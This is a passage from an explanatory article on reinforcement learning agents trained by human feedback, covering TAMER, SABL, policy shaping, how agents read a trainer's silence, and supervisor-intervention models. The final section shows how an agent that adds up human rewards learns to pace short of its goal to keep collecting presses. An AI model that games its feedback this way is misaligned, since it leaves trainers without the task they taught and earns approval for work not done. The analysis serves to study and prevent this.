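# Sparse, withheld, delayed and missing feedback in reinforcement learning agents trained by human users

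## How an agent learns from a person's feedback, and how that feedback falls short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces those numbers. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer watches the agent and provides them instead. This human feedback signals approval or disapproval, often coded as +1 or -1. People have trained game characters, robots and language models this way.

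People give feedback much less regularly than a programmed rule does. Trainers react a moment late, let many actions pass without comment, sometimes stay silent on purpose, and eventually stop watching. What the agent learns depends on which of these happened and on what its designer assumed about them.

### A robot ten steps from its goal

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, aims to reach cell 10, and moves one cell forward or back at each time step. A user with a remote control can press +1, press -1 or do nothing.

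The robot's *state* is its situation at a given step, here the cell number. Its *actions* are forward and back. A *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and a *reward* is the number it receives after an action. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model in the field.

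Leave the user out for a moment and suppose that a sensor at the goal pays a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. A standard agent tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. From cell 0 the reward comes with the tenth action, so the best possible return is $\gamma^9$, which is about 0.91 for a gamma of 0.99 and about 0.39 for a gamma of 0.9. With a gamma of 0 the return is 0, because it counts only the reward for the next action. Researchers call an agent with this setting *myopic*.

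A *value function* holds the returns that the agent expects. The most common kind, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An agent with correct values needs only to take the *greedy action*, the one it currently rates highest. It has to learn those values first, and a common method is Q-learning, which Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, write as an update after every step:

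$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate, and $s'$ is the state the agent lands in. Learning is slow in the corridor. If every estimate starts at 0 and the robot walks straight to the goal each time, the first run changes only the estimate for cell 9, the second also changes the one for cell 8, and the estimate for cell 0 doesn't change until the tenth. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which earlier actions a reward is for.

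A robot that always took the greedy action might also never find the goal, because nothing would make it try the actions it rates low. The simplest remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the robot acts at random with a small probability epsilon and otherwise acts greedily. Parisi and colleagues point out that Q-learning reaches the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but that the agent performs best only once it stops experimenting. Designers therefore tend to lower epsilon during training, following a rule called the *exploration schedule*.

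### A reward to add up, or a label on what just happened

Now remove the sensor and give the user the remote. It is less obvious than it looks what a +1 means.

The agent can treat a person's feedback as an ordinary reward and add it into the return, as the early user-trained agents did. Cobot lived in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, where it learned actions such as proposing topics of conversation. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment, which other users gave by typing verbs. In Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated cooking task from the same decade as Cobot, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal added a human teacher's signal to the task's own rewards. Both systems applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the summed rewards.

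Alternatively, the +1 is a label on recent behaviour, telling the agent that moving forward in cell 4 was good. The agent then has no rewards to add up. It needs to learn which actions the person labels as good and take those.

The two readings suit different ways of giving feedback. If the user presses +1 only once, when the robot reaches cell 10, an agent that adds up its feedback can eventually learn the whole walk, because the return spreads the value of that press back to cell 0. An agent that reads feedback as labels learns little beyond the last step. If the user instead presses +1 for each step forward and -1 for each step back, the label-reading agent can learn the right action for the whole corridor within a run or two. The adding agent can learn from those presses too, but if the user rewards steps forward and gives no feedback for steps back, it may learn to pace back and forth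 because that earns more than finishing the walk.

In practice, early systems already tended to treat feedback as labels. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) collected the discount factors of past projects and found them unusually low. Cobot used 0.7 and Thomaz and Breazeal's agent used 0.75, whereas tasks with programmed rewards rarely go below 0.9. At 0.7, feedback that comes with the tenth action counts for only 4% of its full value at the first, so the agent mostly learns what people think of its last few moves.

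### TAMER

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats human feedback purely as a label on the agent's actions, with the discount factor gamma set to 0 (Knox and Stone, 2008). The method has three modules. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to tasks too fast for a trainer to judge each action before the next one begins.

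The *credit assigner* determines which actions a press refers to. In a slow task, it assigns the press to one action. In a fast task, it divides the press among the last few steps, weighting each by the probability that the trainer was reacting to it.

The *reward model* is a learned function, $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$, that predicts what feedback the trainer would give for a state and action. The agent learns it by ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action as the input and the trainer's press as the correct answer. When a press $h$ arrives, the agent computes the error $h - \hat{R}_H(s,a)$ and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. Knox and Stone wanted a model that updates quickly and favours recent data, because they suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves.

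The *action selector* chooses the action with the highest predicted human reward, $\arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0, the return is just the immediate reward, so the reward model is also the value function.

In the corridor, all predictions start at 0 and the robot picks at random. If it steps back from cell 3 and the user presses -1, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the prediction for "back, in cell 3" to -0.2. The prediction for "forward" is still 0, so the robot goes forward the next time it is in cell 3. It learned this without any value being passed back from the goal. The user's disapproval also made the robot try a different action, which is the purpose of epsilon. Knox and Stone found in 2009 that greedy choice explored enough in their tasks, though they expected problems when a trainer does not know about an action or how much it is worth.

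All of this assumes that a trainer who judges an action has already considered its long-term impact, as *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal) puts it. Each press is then a full verdict on the action, and the agent doesn't need to look ahead. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) contrasts human feedback with programmed reward. The goal sensor is flawless by definition, since it defines the task, but it gives little information, because nine of its ten readings on a perfect run are identical. Every press distinguishes good from bad, though human feedback is flawed because people make mistakes, get bored and settle for too little. A footnote adds that human feedback can still be "sparsely delivered". A user who presses twice in an afternoon has given very little feedback, but each press gives more information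 about the action it judges than a thousand zeros from the sensor.

In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris, with two practice runs each before the one that counted. By the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines on average, compared with 5 for the fastest-learning self-taught agent in the comparison. Given thousands of games, though, the best self-taught programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Li and colleagues saw much the same in a version of Super Mario. A TAMER agent trained by one of the researchers reached 120 points in 12 episodes, while a standard learner needed about 500, and a more elaborate learner ended up higher, near 149. So the agents trained on human labels learned faster but ended up performing worse than the best of the others. The Tetris trainers knew nothing about the algorithm, so their success is some evidence that people do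 give feedback in the way the premise requires. However, Tetris is an easy test, because anyone can see at once whether a piece has landed well.

The premise can fail. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) considers a trainer who rewards each step by itself and leaves the agent to account for later rewards, and concludes that TAMER then learns a bad policy. For example, a user might press -1 when the robot drives onto a wet patch in cell 4 and +1 three times when it reaches the goal. With gamma at 0.99, the return from cell 0 is about 1.8, so the trip is worthwhile despite the wet patch. But a TAMER robot that has learned to predict these presses will always turn back at cell 3, because it predicts -1 for the wet patch and 0 for going back. The user's feedback is reasonable, but TAMER needed a +1 on the wet step because that step leads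 to the goal.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that, even when the premise holds, the trainer has to teach the correct action in every situation and cannot simply indicate the goal. The user therefore has to give feedback often, but much of the time will give none.

### Five things that people call sparse

The original version of TAMER does not update when the trainer presses nothing. In 2008, Knox and Stone treated a signal of 0 as an unlabelled example because the trainer might have left the agent to run its learned policy, and the 2009 paper adds that the trainer may not be paying attention. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, a 2024 study of agents that learn from a trainer's voice, still uses the same rule. But an empty entry in the agent's record can have several causes, and papers tend to call the feedback "sparse" in every case.

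Strictly, a *sparse reward* is one that the agent always observes but that is zero or uninformative at most steps. The standard example is the goal sensor, whose zeros are accurate information about the task.

*Withheld feedback* is feedback that the trainer chooses not to give. Knox and Stone give the example of a trainer who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every action that helps and withholding reward for the rest, so her silence means that the action didn't help. If a trainer spoke up only when something went wrong, silence would mean that the action was fine.

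With *sporadic feedback*, the user responds to only some of the steps that deserve feedback, through inattention or chance. For example, a user may have an opinion about a step but not give it because they are looking at a phone.

With an *unobserved reward*, the action has a reward but the agent does not see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The rewards stop coming, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. In this framework, a separate process called the monitor sits between the reward and the agent, and when it hides the reward, the agent receives the symbol ⊥ instead of a number. Sporadic feedback also leaves judgments unseen, so the two overlap. But the monitor has its own state, such as where the supervisor is, and the agent's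 actions may affect it. For example, a robot could wait for its user to return, or go and ask. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes unobserved rewards from the older problem of partial observability, in which the agent cannot fully see the state of the world. The corridor robot does not have that older problem, because it always observes which cell it is in.

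Rewards can be unobserved without being sparse. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor where nearly every cell gives an informative reward, but the rewards for the coins stay hidden until the agent gives up some reward to reveal them. As a result, an agent that assumes the best about whatever it has not seen settles for the wrong coin.

*Delayed feedback* on an action arrives after the agent has acted again. Suppose the robot moves twice a second and the user takes 0.7 seconds to react. Every press then comes one step after the move the user is judging.

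In this example, the robot makes one mistake. It goes forward three times, back once, then forward eight times to the goal, twelve steps in all. The remote records + for +1, - for -1, and 0 if nobody presses a button. In every case except the sensor and the trainer who withholds feedback, the user means to give + for each step forward and - for the step back.

| Condition | What happens | Log of the twelve steps | What the entry for step 4, the mistake, stands for |
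|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | A sensor pays 1 at the goal | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 + | A true reward of zero |
| Withheld feedback | The user approves of forward steps and meets the mistake with silence | + + + 0 + + + + + + + + | Disapproval |
| Sporadic feedback | The user glances away during step 4 | + + + 0 + + + + + + + + | A -1 that the user failed to press |
| Unobserved reward | The user is out of the room for step 4 | + + + 0 + + + + + + + + | A -1 that the user would have pressed |
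| Delayed feedback | Each press lands one step late | 0 + + + - + + + + + + + | Approval of step 3 |

Three of the five logs are identical. When feedback is delayed, the log is misleading, which is worse than incomplete, because the mistake received a + and the recovery from it received a -.

If the user gives slightly less feedback, all five cases can produce the same log. For example, a log of eleven zeros followed by a + could come from the sensor, from a user who decided to say nothing until the robot arrived, from one who happened to look up at the last moment, from one who had just come back into the room, or from one who pressed only once, for step 11, and was late. No learning algorithm can distinguish these cases using that log alone. It needs more runs, a record of when the user was present, or an assumption about how the feedback was produced.

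Often, the assumption that silence is a rating comes from the format used to record feedback. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes TAMER's feedback as taking the values -1, 0 and 1, which puts silence on the same scale as presses of the two buttons. The original algorithm skips the zeros, but the version that Knox and Stone ran in their 2014 grid-world experiments labels each new experience 0 and learns from that label if no press arrives.

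Suppose the user leaves after step 3 and doesn't return. The log has three +'s and nine 0's. An agent that averages the entries for its eleven forward steps will rate going forward at 0.27, although the user would have pressed +1 for every one. An agent that skips the zeros keeps its estimate at 1. But with the trainer who responded to the mistake by staying silent, an agent that skips the zeros discards her only feedback on it.

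## What an agent should conclude when the trainer says nothing

Before training starts, the designer has to choose what the agent does when the user gives no feedback. The agent can record a reward of 0, leave its estimates unchanged, or work out from the user's habits whether silence more often follows good actions or bad ones.

### Recording a zero

Suppose the corridor robot is myopic and has a learning rate of 0.2, so each entry moves an estimate a fifth of the way towards the new value. The user has praised going forward in cell 4 so often that its estimate is 1.0, and is now satisfied and stops pressing. Each silent visit then multiplies the estimate by 0.8, leaving 0.33 after five visits and 0.11 after ten.

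The robot still goes forward at that point, as long as its estimate for going back is 0 or less, but a single mistake by the trainer can now change its choice. When the estimate for going forward is 1.0, one accidental -1 lowers it to 0.6, and the robot still goes forward. At 0.11, the same accident lowers it to about -0.11, and the robot tries going back instead. An accidental +1 for going back would also be enough, since it would raise that estimate from 0 to 0.2. Such accidents are common. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) estimated that volunteers training a virtual dog made a mistake in about 8.5% of their judgments. So a trainer who is happy with the robot and stops rewarding it slowly erases what they taught it.

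Zeros also distort the ranking of actions when feedback is sporadic. If the user presses +1 30% of the time the robot takes an action, the action's estimated value stays around 0.3, however good the action is. If the user happens to notice a mediocre action more often and rewards it 40% of the time, the robot will come to prefer the mediocre one.

*Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) points out that when silence is treated as a reward of 0, it isn't clear what the agent should do. It could repeat the action, because 0 is better than -1, or try another, because that might have earned +1. A standard learner moves its estimate of the action's value toward 0, so silence lowers positive estimates and raises negative ones, whatever the trainer meant by it.

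### Skipping the update

TAMER's rule of skipping silent entries avoids both the decay and the distorted ranking, but it slows learning when the trainer rewards good actions and ignores bad ones. In a task with four possible moves in each situation, only one of them right, an agent that skips silent entries learns nothing from a wrong move, so its four estimates stay equal and it keeps picking at random. It needs four attempts on average to find the right move, while an agent that ruled out each move that met with silence would need two and a half.

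Mistaken rewards are a worse problem. If this trainer accidentally presses +1 for a wrong move once, the agent will repeat the move. The trainer then goes back to giving no feedback on it, and the agent learns nothing from the silence, so the error remains until the trainer breaks their habit and presses -1.

### Working out what the silence means

Dog trainers often give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a missing treat is evidence that the dog did something wrong. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this reasoning into an algorithm called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL).

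SABL assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind, written $\lambda^*$, and compares each action with it. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. If the trainer thinks the action was correct, they press +1, except that with probability $\mu^+$ they withhold the reward and do nothing. If they think it was wrong, they press -1, except that with probability $\mu^-$ they withhold the punishment. The two $\mu$ values describe the trainer's strategy. Silence can follow an action in two ways, depending on whether the trainer judged it correctly, so its probability is:

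$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct action}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^+ + \varepsilon\,\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong action}) = \varepsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^-$$

Consider a trainer who errs 10% of the time, withholds reward 10% of the time and withholds punishment 90% of the time. Silence follows a correct action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a wrong action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the agent starts out 50% sure that its action was correct, Bayes' rule gives:

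$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.82} = 0.18$$

One silence lowers the probability that the action was correct from 50% to 18%, and a second lowers it to about 5%. If the trainer instead withholds reward 90% of the time and punishment 10% of the time, one silence raises the probability from 50% to 82%. If the two rates are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so the probability stays at 50%. An agent that assumes equal rates therefore ignores silence, as TAMER does.

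A press of +1 raises the probability from 50% to 90% under any of these strategies, because its effect depends only on the error rate. So silence from a trainer with a strong habit is nearly as informative as a press.

SABL keeps a table with the probability that each action is the right one in each situation. With four possible actions, each starts at 25%. After one silence from the trainer who mostly rewards, the probability for the action the agent tried falls to about 7% and the other three rise to about 31% each, so the agent tries one of those next.

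Loftin and colleagues explain why giving silence a fixed value above 0 doesn't produce the same result as SABL. Suppose the trainer only punishes, and the agent records each silence as +0.5. If the agent has already rated an action at +1, every silent approval pulls that estimate down towards 0.5, and the agent may eventually switch to another action. In SABL, each silent approval raises the agent's estimate of the probability that the action is right.

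SABL has to know the trainer's strategy in advance, which is rarely possible. A second version, inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates that strategy during training. Suppose the trainer's explicit feedback has already shown which action is right in a few situations. The agent can count how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. If nearly all the silences followed wrong actions, it can treat silence elsewhere as disapproval.

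In practice I-SABL estimates the strategy and the policy together, by a method called expectation maximization. It starts with a random guess at the policy, works out which strategies would best explain the recorded feedback under that guess, uses those strategies to improve the guess, and repeats until the policy stops changing. For each situation $o$, the improved guess is the action $a$ with the highest score:

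$$\alpha\,\bigl(h_a^{o,+} - h_a^{o,-}\bigr) + \beta\,h_a^{o,0}$$

The three $h$ terms count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed the action. $\alpha$ is the weight of a press, not the learning rate, and $\beta$ is the weight of a silence. If the agent were certain that its trainer was the one in the example above, a press would have a weight of about 2.2 and a silence about -1.5, so a silence would count as roughly 70% of a punishment. For a trainer who mostly punishes, $\beta$ is positive. While the agent knows little about the trainer's strategy, $\beta$ stays close to 0 and silence has little effect.

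### How people used silence, and whether reading it helped

Loftin and colleagues tested these algorithms with people in two online studies. Each participant trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The task was a *contextual bandit*, meaning that the dog's move did not affect where the next rat appeared. Participants could reward, punish or do nothing, and they ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

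The researchers sorted sessions by whether the trainer responded more than half the time to correct actions, and likewise to incorrect ones. Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused: people usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In another 93, the balanced sessions, people usually responded to both. Only 6 were punishment-focused and 3 were mostly silent.

However, the researchers had recruited partly from dog-training forums, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. When they repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 86% of the 519 sessions they analysed were balanced and 11% were reward-focused. Drawing the learner as a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog made no statistically significant difference. Reward-focused training is therefore common enough to matter,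 but its frequency depends a lot on who the trainers are.

In the first performance study, 71 of the 126 participants finished training at least one agent. The study compared SABL with two algorithms that convert feedback to numbers and average them, one that records silence as 0, like Cobot, and one that skips it, like TAMER. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 19% for the algorithm that recorded silence as 0 and 17% for the one that skipped it.

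The researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, so this large advantage came from how it handled the presses rather than from reading silence. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, since SABL used only the last press after each action, which let people correct a slip, while the other two added up all the presses.

The second study tested the reading of silence by comparing I-SABL with SABL, which ignores silence. Of its 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one agent. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast until the dog had three quarters of the task right, probably because I-SABL needs some button presses before it can estimate the trainer's strategy. Nearly all these participants had trained dogs, and most sessions were reward-focused, so silence was unusually informative. The study did not include the two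 numeric algorithms, so there is no direct comparison between them and I-SABL with human trainers.

The 2015 paper concludes that its algorithms also need less feedback than numeric ones. Its user studies report the number of actions the agent took, though. It counts presses only for simulated trainers, in a 15 by 15 grid where the agent had to work out which of 192 possible tasks the trainer had in mind:

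| Simulated trainer | Learner | Steps to identify the task | Presses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | I-SABL | 44 | 39 |
| Balanced | SABL ignoring silence | 47 | 41 |
| Reward-focused | I-SABL | 69 | 54 |
| Reward-focused | SABL ignoring silence | 153 | 71 |
| Reward-focused | SABL reading silence as approval | Failed in most runs | – |
| Punishment-focused | I-SABL | 76 | 15 |
| Punishment-focused | SABL ignoring silence | 191 | 37 |
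| Punishment-focused | SABL reading silence as disapproval | Failed in most runs | – |

The punishment-focused trainer needed so few presses because the agent made fewer mistakes as it learned, and I-SABL treated the growing silence as approval. These simulated trainers followed SABL's model exactly, which is the best case for SABL. Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented the agent from learning.

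### Policy shaping and the Pac-Man study

*Policy shaping*, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, also treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of work as the recognition that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward. Unlike SABL, policy shaping combines the person's feedback with a task reward, and in its original form it ignores silence.

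The algorithm assumes that each press is right with probability $C$. If an action has received $\delta$ more positive presses than negative ones in a given state, the probability that it is good is:

$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\delta}}{C^{\delta} + (1-C)^{\delta}}$$

With $C$ at 0.7, one positive press gives an action a probability of 70%, two give it 84%, and an action without feedback stays at 50%. The agent also learns from the task's rewards by Q-learning, which gives a second probability for choosing each action. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Feedback therefore affects which action the agent chooses without changing the reward it tries to maximize.

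Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were willing to give a lot of feedback, but still stayed silent about 30% of the time. They first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. Then half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

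The researchers measured the quality of each person's feedback by giving it to a learning agent and averaging its scores over 1,000 games:

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher that knows one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
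| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People beat the simulated teacher because they approved of several ways to win, while the simulated teacher criticized anything that differed from its own way. Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback much less useful. Fatigue can't easily explain this, since the other group judged the mirrored videos at the same stage and did nearly as well as before.

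The researchers then varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as approval worked best both for feedback that people gave without instructions and for feedback from people who had been told that silence would mean disapproval. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, cites the study as showing that instructions can change what a trainer's silence means. The results support the weaker claim that instructions change how useful the feedback is, because they didn't change which interpretation worked best.

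Cederborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. People may tend to mean silence as approval, so strongly that instructions mostly interfere. Alternatively, the result may come from the videos, because the experimenters played the filmed games and their moves were better than random. When the team labelled every filmed move "good" without using any human feedback, the agent did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad".

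The second explanation fits the arithmetic of SABL. Suppose 90% of the filmed moves were good. Silence from the reward-focused trainer in the earlier example would lower the probability that a given move was good to 66%, which is still above the 50% that policy shaping gives a move nobody has judged. The agent should still favour the move, even though the trainer's silence counted against it. What an agent should conclude from silence therefore depends on both the trainer's habits and how well the agent was already doing, and the Pac-Man study can't separate the two.

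### When the trainer's habits change

SABL assumes that a trainer keeps the same strategy throughout, but people sometimes change theirs. In the first rat-chasing study, 85% of sessions followed a single strategy, and the most common change was from ignoring mistakes to punishing them. One participant described rewarding every correct move at first and only some of them later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence from that participant indicated a mistake at first, but later gave the agent very little information.

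Trainers changed strategy far more often when Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, moved to a task with many steps. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers taught a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to a purple room, and 26 of them changed strategy at least once. In about 81% of training sessions the workers mostly said nothing, a strategy that hardly appeared in the rat-chasing task. The dog often did the right thing unprompted, so people let it carry on. In 90% of the cases where a worker switched from punishing mistakes to mostly saying nothing, the dog had already learned the command.

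An agent with a fixed interpretation of silence can go badly wrong when its trainer gives less praise as the agent improves, a strategy that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends because it is less work for the trainer. Suppose SABL assumes the reward-focused trainer from the example, and the user rewards going forward three times, is satisfied, and stops giving rewards. After five silences, the robot rates going forward below a move it has never tried. The agent that records silence as 0 would still have a positive estimate for going forward. Inferring the meaning of silence can therefore erase good behaviour faster than recording zeros if the inference is out of date.

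I-SABL can partly adapt to a trainer who starts withholding reward. If the trainer is often silent after actions that the algorithm has already identified as correct, its estimate of how often the trainer withholds reward rises, and it stops treating silence as disapproval. It adjusts slowly because it gives old and new feedback equal weight. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover changes in the trainer's strategy, but they did not build this extension.

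The other common objection is that the trainer may not be paying attention. If a trainer who only punishes looks away, an agent that reads silence as approval will count every unseen mistake as a success. The same problem arises with a chatbot user who never uses the rating buttons. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) takes the opposite approach to SABL and treats missing feedback as lost at random, which avoids this error but ignores any information the silence carried.

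SABL can handle a trainer who is inattentive at a steady rate. If the reward-focused trainer looks away half the time, whatever the robot is doing, silence follows a correct action with probability 0.59 and a wrong one with probability 0.91. Silence then lowers the agent's confidence from 50% to 39%, instead of to 18%. I-SABL would learn this weaker interpretation by itself, because the missed presses raise both of its withholding rates. It would still misinterpret silence from a trainer who watches closely for ten minutes and then leaves the room, because the average rates are wrong for both periods.

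### Supervisors who step in only when needed

Recent work on silence mostly concerns robots whose supervisors take over or stop them when something goes wrong. This is close to punishment-focused training, so it is natural to interpret silence as approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how reliable that interpretation is.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes and to correct it when they saw fit. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. For half of them the robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials, and for the other half in only 25%. People supervising the good robot failed to correct 2.8% of its failures, while those supervising the poor one failed to correct 11.3%. The good robot also received more unnecessary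 corrections, 9.8% against 2.0%. The paper suggests that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. In SABL's terms, the rate of withheld punishment depends on how good the agent is, so it will change as the agent learns even if the trainer never decides to change strategy.

People also wait before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced participant described giving the robot time to explore before intervening, while novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising a simulated robot also tended to take over when its progress stalled. A few seconds of silence may therefore mean only that the supervisor hasn't decided whether to intervene.

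Several algorithms now model the decision to intervene. *RLIF* (2023) simulates experts who step in with a fixed probability once the robot's action is worse than theirs by more than a set amount. Under that rule, silence means either that the action was close enough or that the expert didn't step in on a bad one. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) fit a model of when people intervene and use it to learn from both the interventions and the steps where the supervisor did nothing. They report that a handful of interventions is enough to learn a policy, and tested the method in simulation, on a real robot arm and with human participants.

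Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, allow for the supervisor's patience explicitly. Their model gives the probability that a supervisor who hasn't yet stopped the robot will do so at step $\tau$:

$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau-t}\, \Delta_t\Bigr)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ measures how much worse the action at step $t$ was than the best available one, $\lambda$ is how strict the supervisor is, and $\rho$ sets how quickly old mistakes fade. Small mistakes can add up until the supervisor stops the agent, so each step without a stop is evidence that the mistakes have not yet added up that far.

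For example, with a strictness of 2 and a $\rho$ of 0.5, a single mistake of size 0.5 followed by perfect actions gives a 63% chance of a stop at the mistake, 39% one step later and 22% the step after that. A supervisor would stay silent through all three steps only 17% of the time. If the robot started out thinking that it was equally likely to have made that mistake or none, three silent steps would lower the probability of the mistake from 50% to about 15%. In the model, a recording that ends without a stop shows only that the supervisor hadn't stopped the robot by then.

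This allows for a supervisor who waits, but still assumes the supervisor is watching. Baur and colleagues simulated the feedback in their experiments, so their supervisors were always watching.

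## Why rewarding good steps and ignoring bad ones can teach an agent to avoid the goal

In the examples about silence, the robot was myopic, so a missing press could only change how it rated one move. Now suppose it looks ahead, adds up all the feedback it expects and counts silence as 0. A trainer who rewards good moves and ignores bad ones can then teach it never to reach the goal. Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and tested it at length in their 2015 *Artificial Intelligence* article on discount factors.

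### How pacing can pay more than arriving

In a constructed example, a robot starts in a corridor ten steps from the goal, and the run ends when it reaches the goal. The user presses +1 for each step towards the goal and gives no feedback for a step back. The robot knows the layout and has already learned to predict these presses.

It could walk to the goal, which earns ten presses. Or it could step forward and back between cells 0 and 1 forever, which earns a press on every other step:

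$$\text{walk} = 1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{9} = \frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{pace} = 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, pacing back and forth is worth about 50.3 and walking to the goal about 9.6. With gamma at 0.7, pacing is worth 2.0 and walking 3.2. Walking is worth more than pacing only when gamma is below about 0.93.

That doesn't mean a robot with a gamma of 0.7 will finish, because it could also walk to cell 9 and pace there. From cell 9, entering the goal earns one last press, worth 1. Stepping back and forth earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is more than 1 whenever gamma is above about 0.62. So even at 0.7 the best plan is to turn around one step short of the goal, though only by a hair:

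| Gamma | Walk to the goal | Pace at the start | Walk to cell 9 and pace there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.24 | 1.96 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.51 | 5.26 | 7.96 |
| 0.99 | 9.56 | 50.25 | 54.09 |

A bigger reward at the goal is a poor fix. At a gamma of 0.99, pacing in cell 9 is worth about 49.7, so the user would have to press the button 50 times when the agent reaches the goal. At a gamma of 1, as Knox and Stone point out, no number of presses is enough, because the loop's total reward grows without limit.

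Punishing the step back removes the gain from pacing. If the user presses -1 for each step back, a trip back and forth adds up to 0 before discounting. Pacing in cell 9 is then worth about -0.5, and the robot enters the goal. But the user has to be consistent. If they reward every forward step and miss one backward step in ten, pacing in cell 9 is worth about 4.5 on average, and the robot stays out of the goal. In this corridor, missing just over 3% of the backward steps is enough to keep it out. In Wang and colleagues' robot-arm study, people supervising the poorly performing robot missed its failures at more than three times that rate.

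*ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on long visual tasks, includes a proof of the general rule. Suppose a reward $F(\varphi,\psi)$ depends only on the agent's progress before a step, $\varphi$, and after it, $\psi$. Ignoring discounting, its total is zero around every loop if and only if it has the form

$$F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

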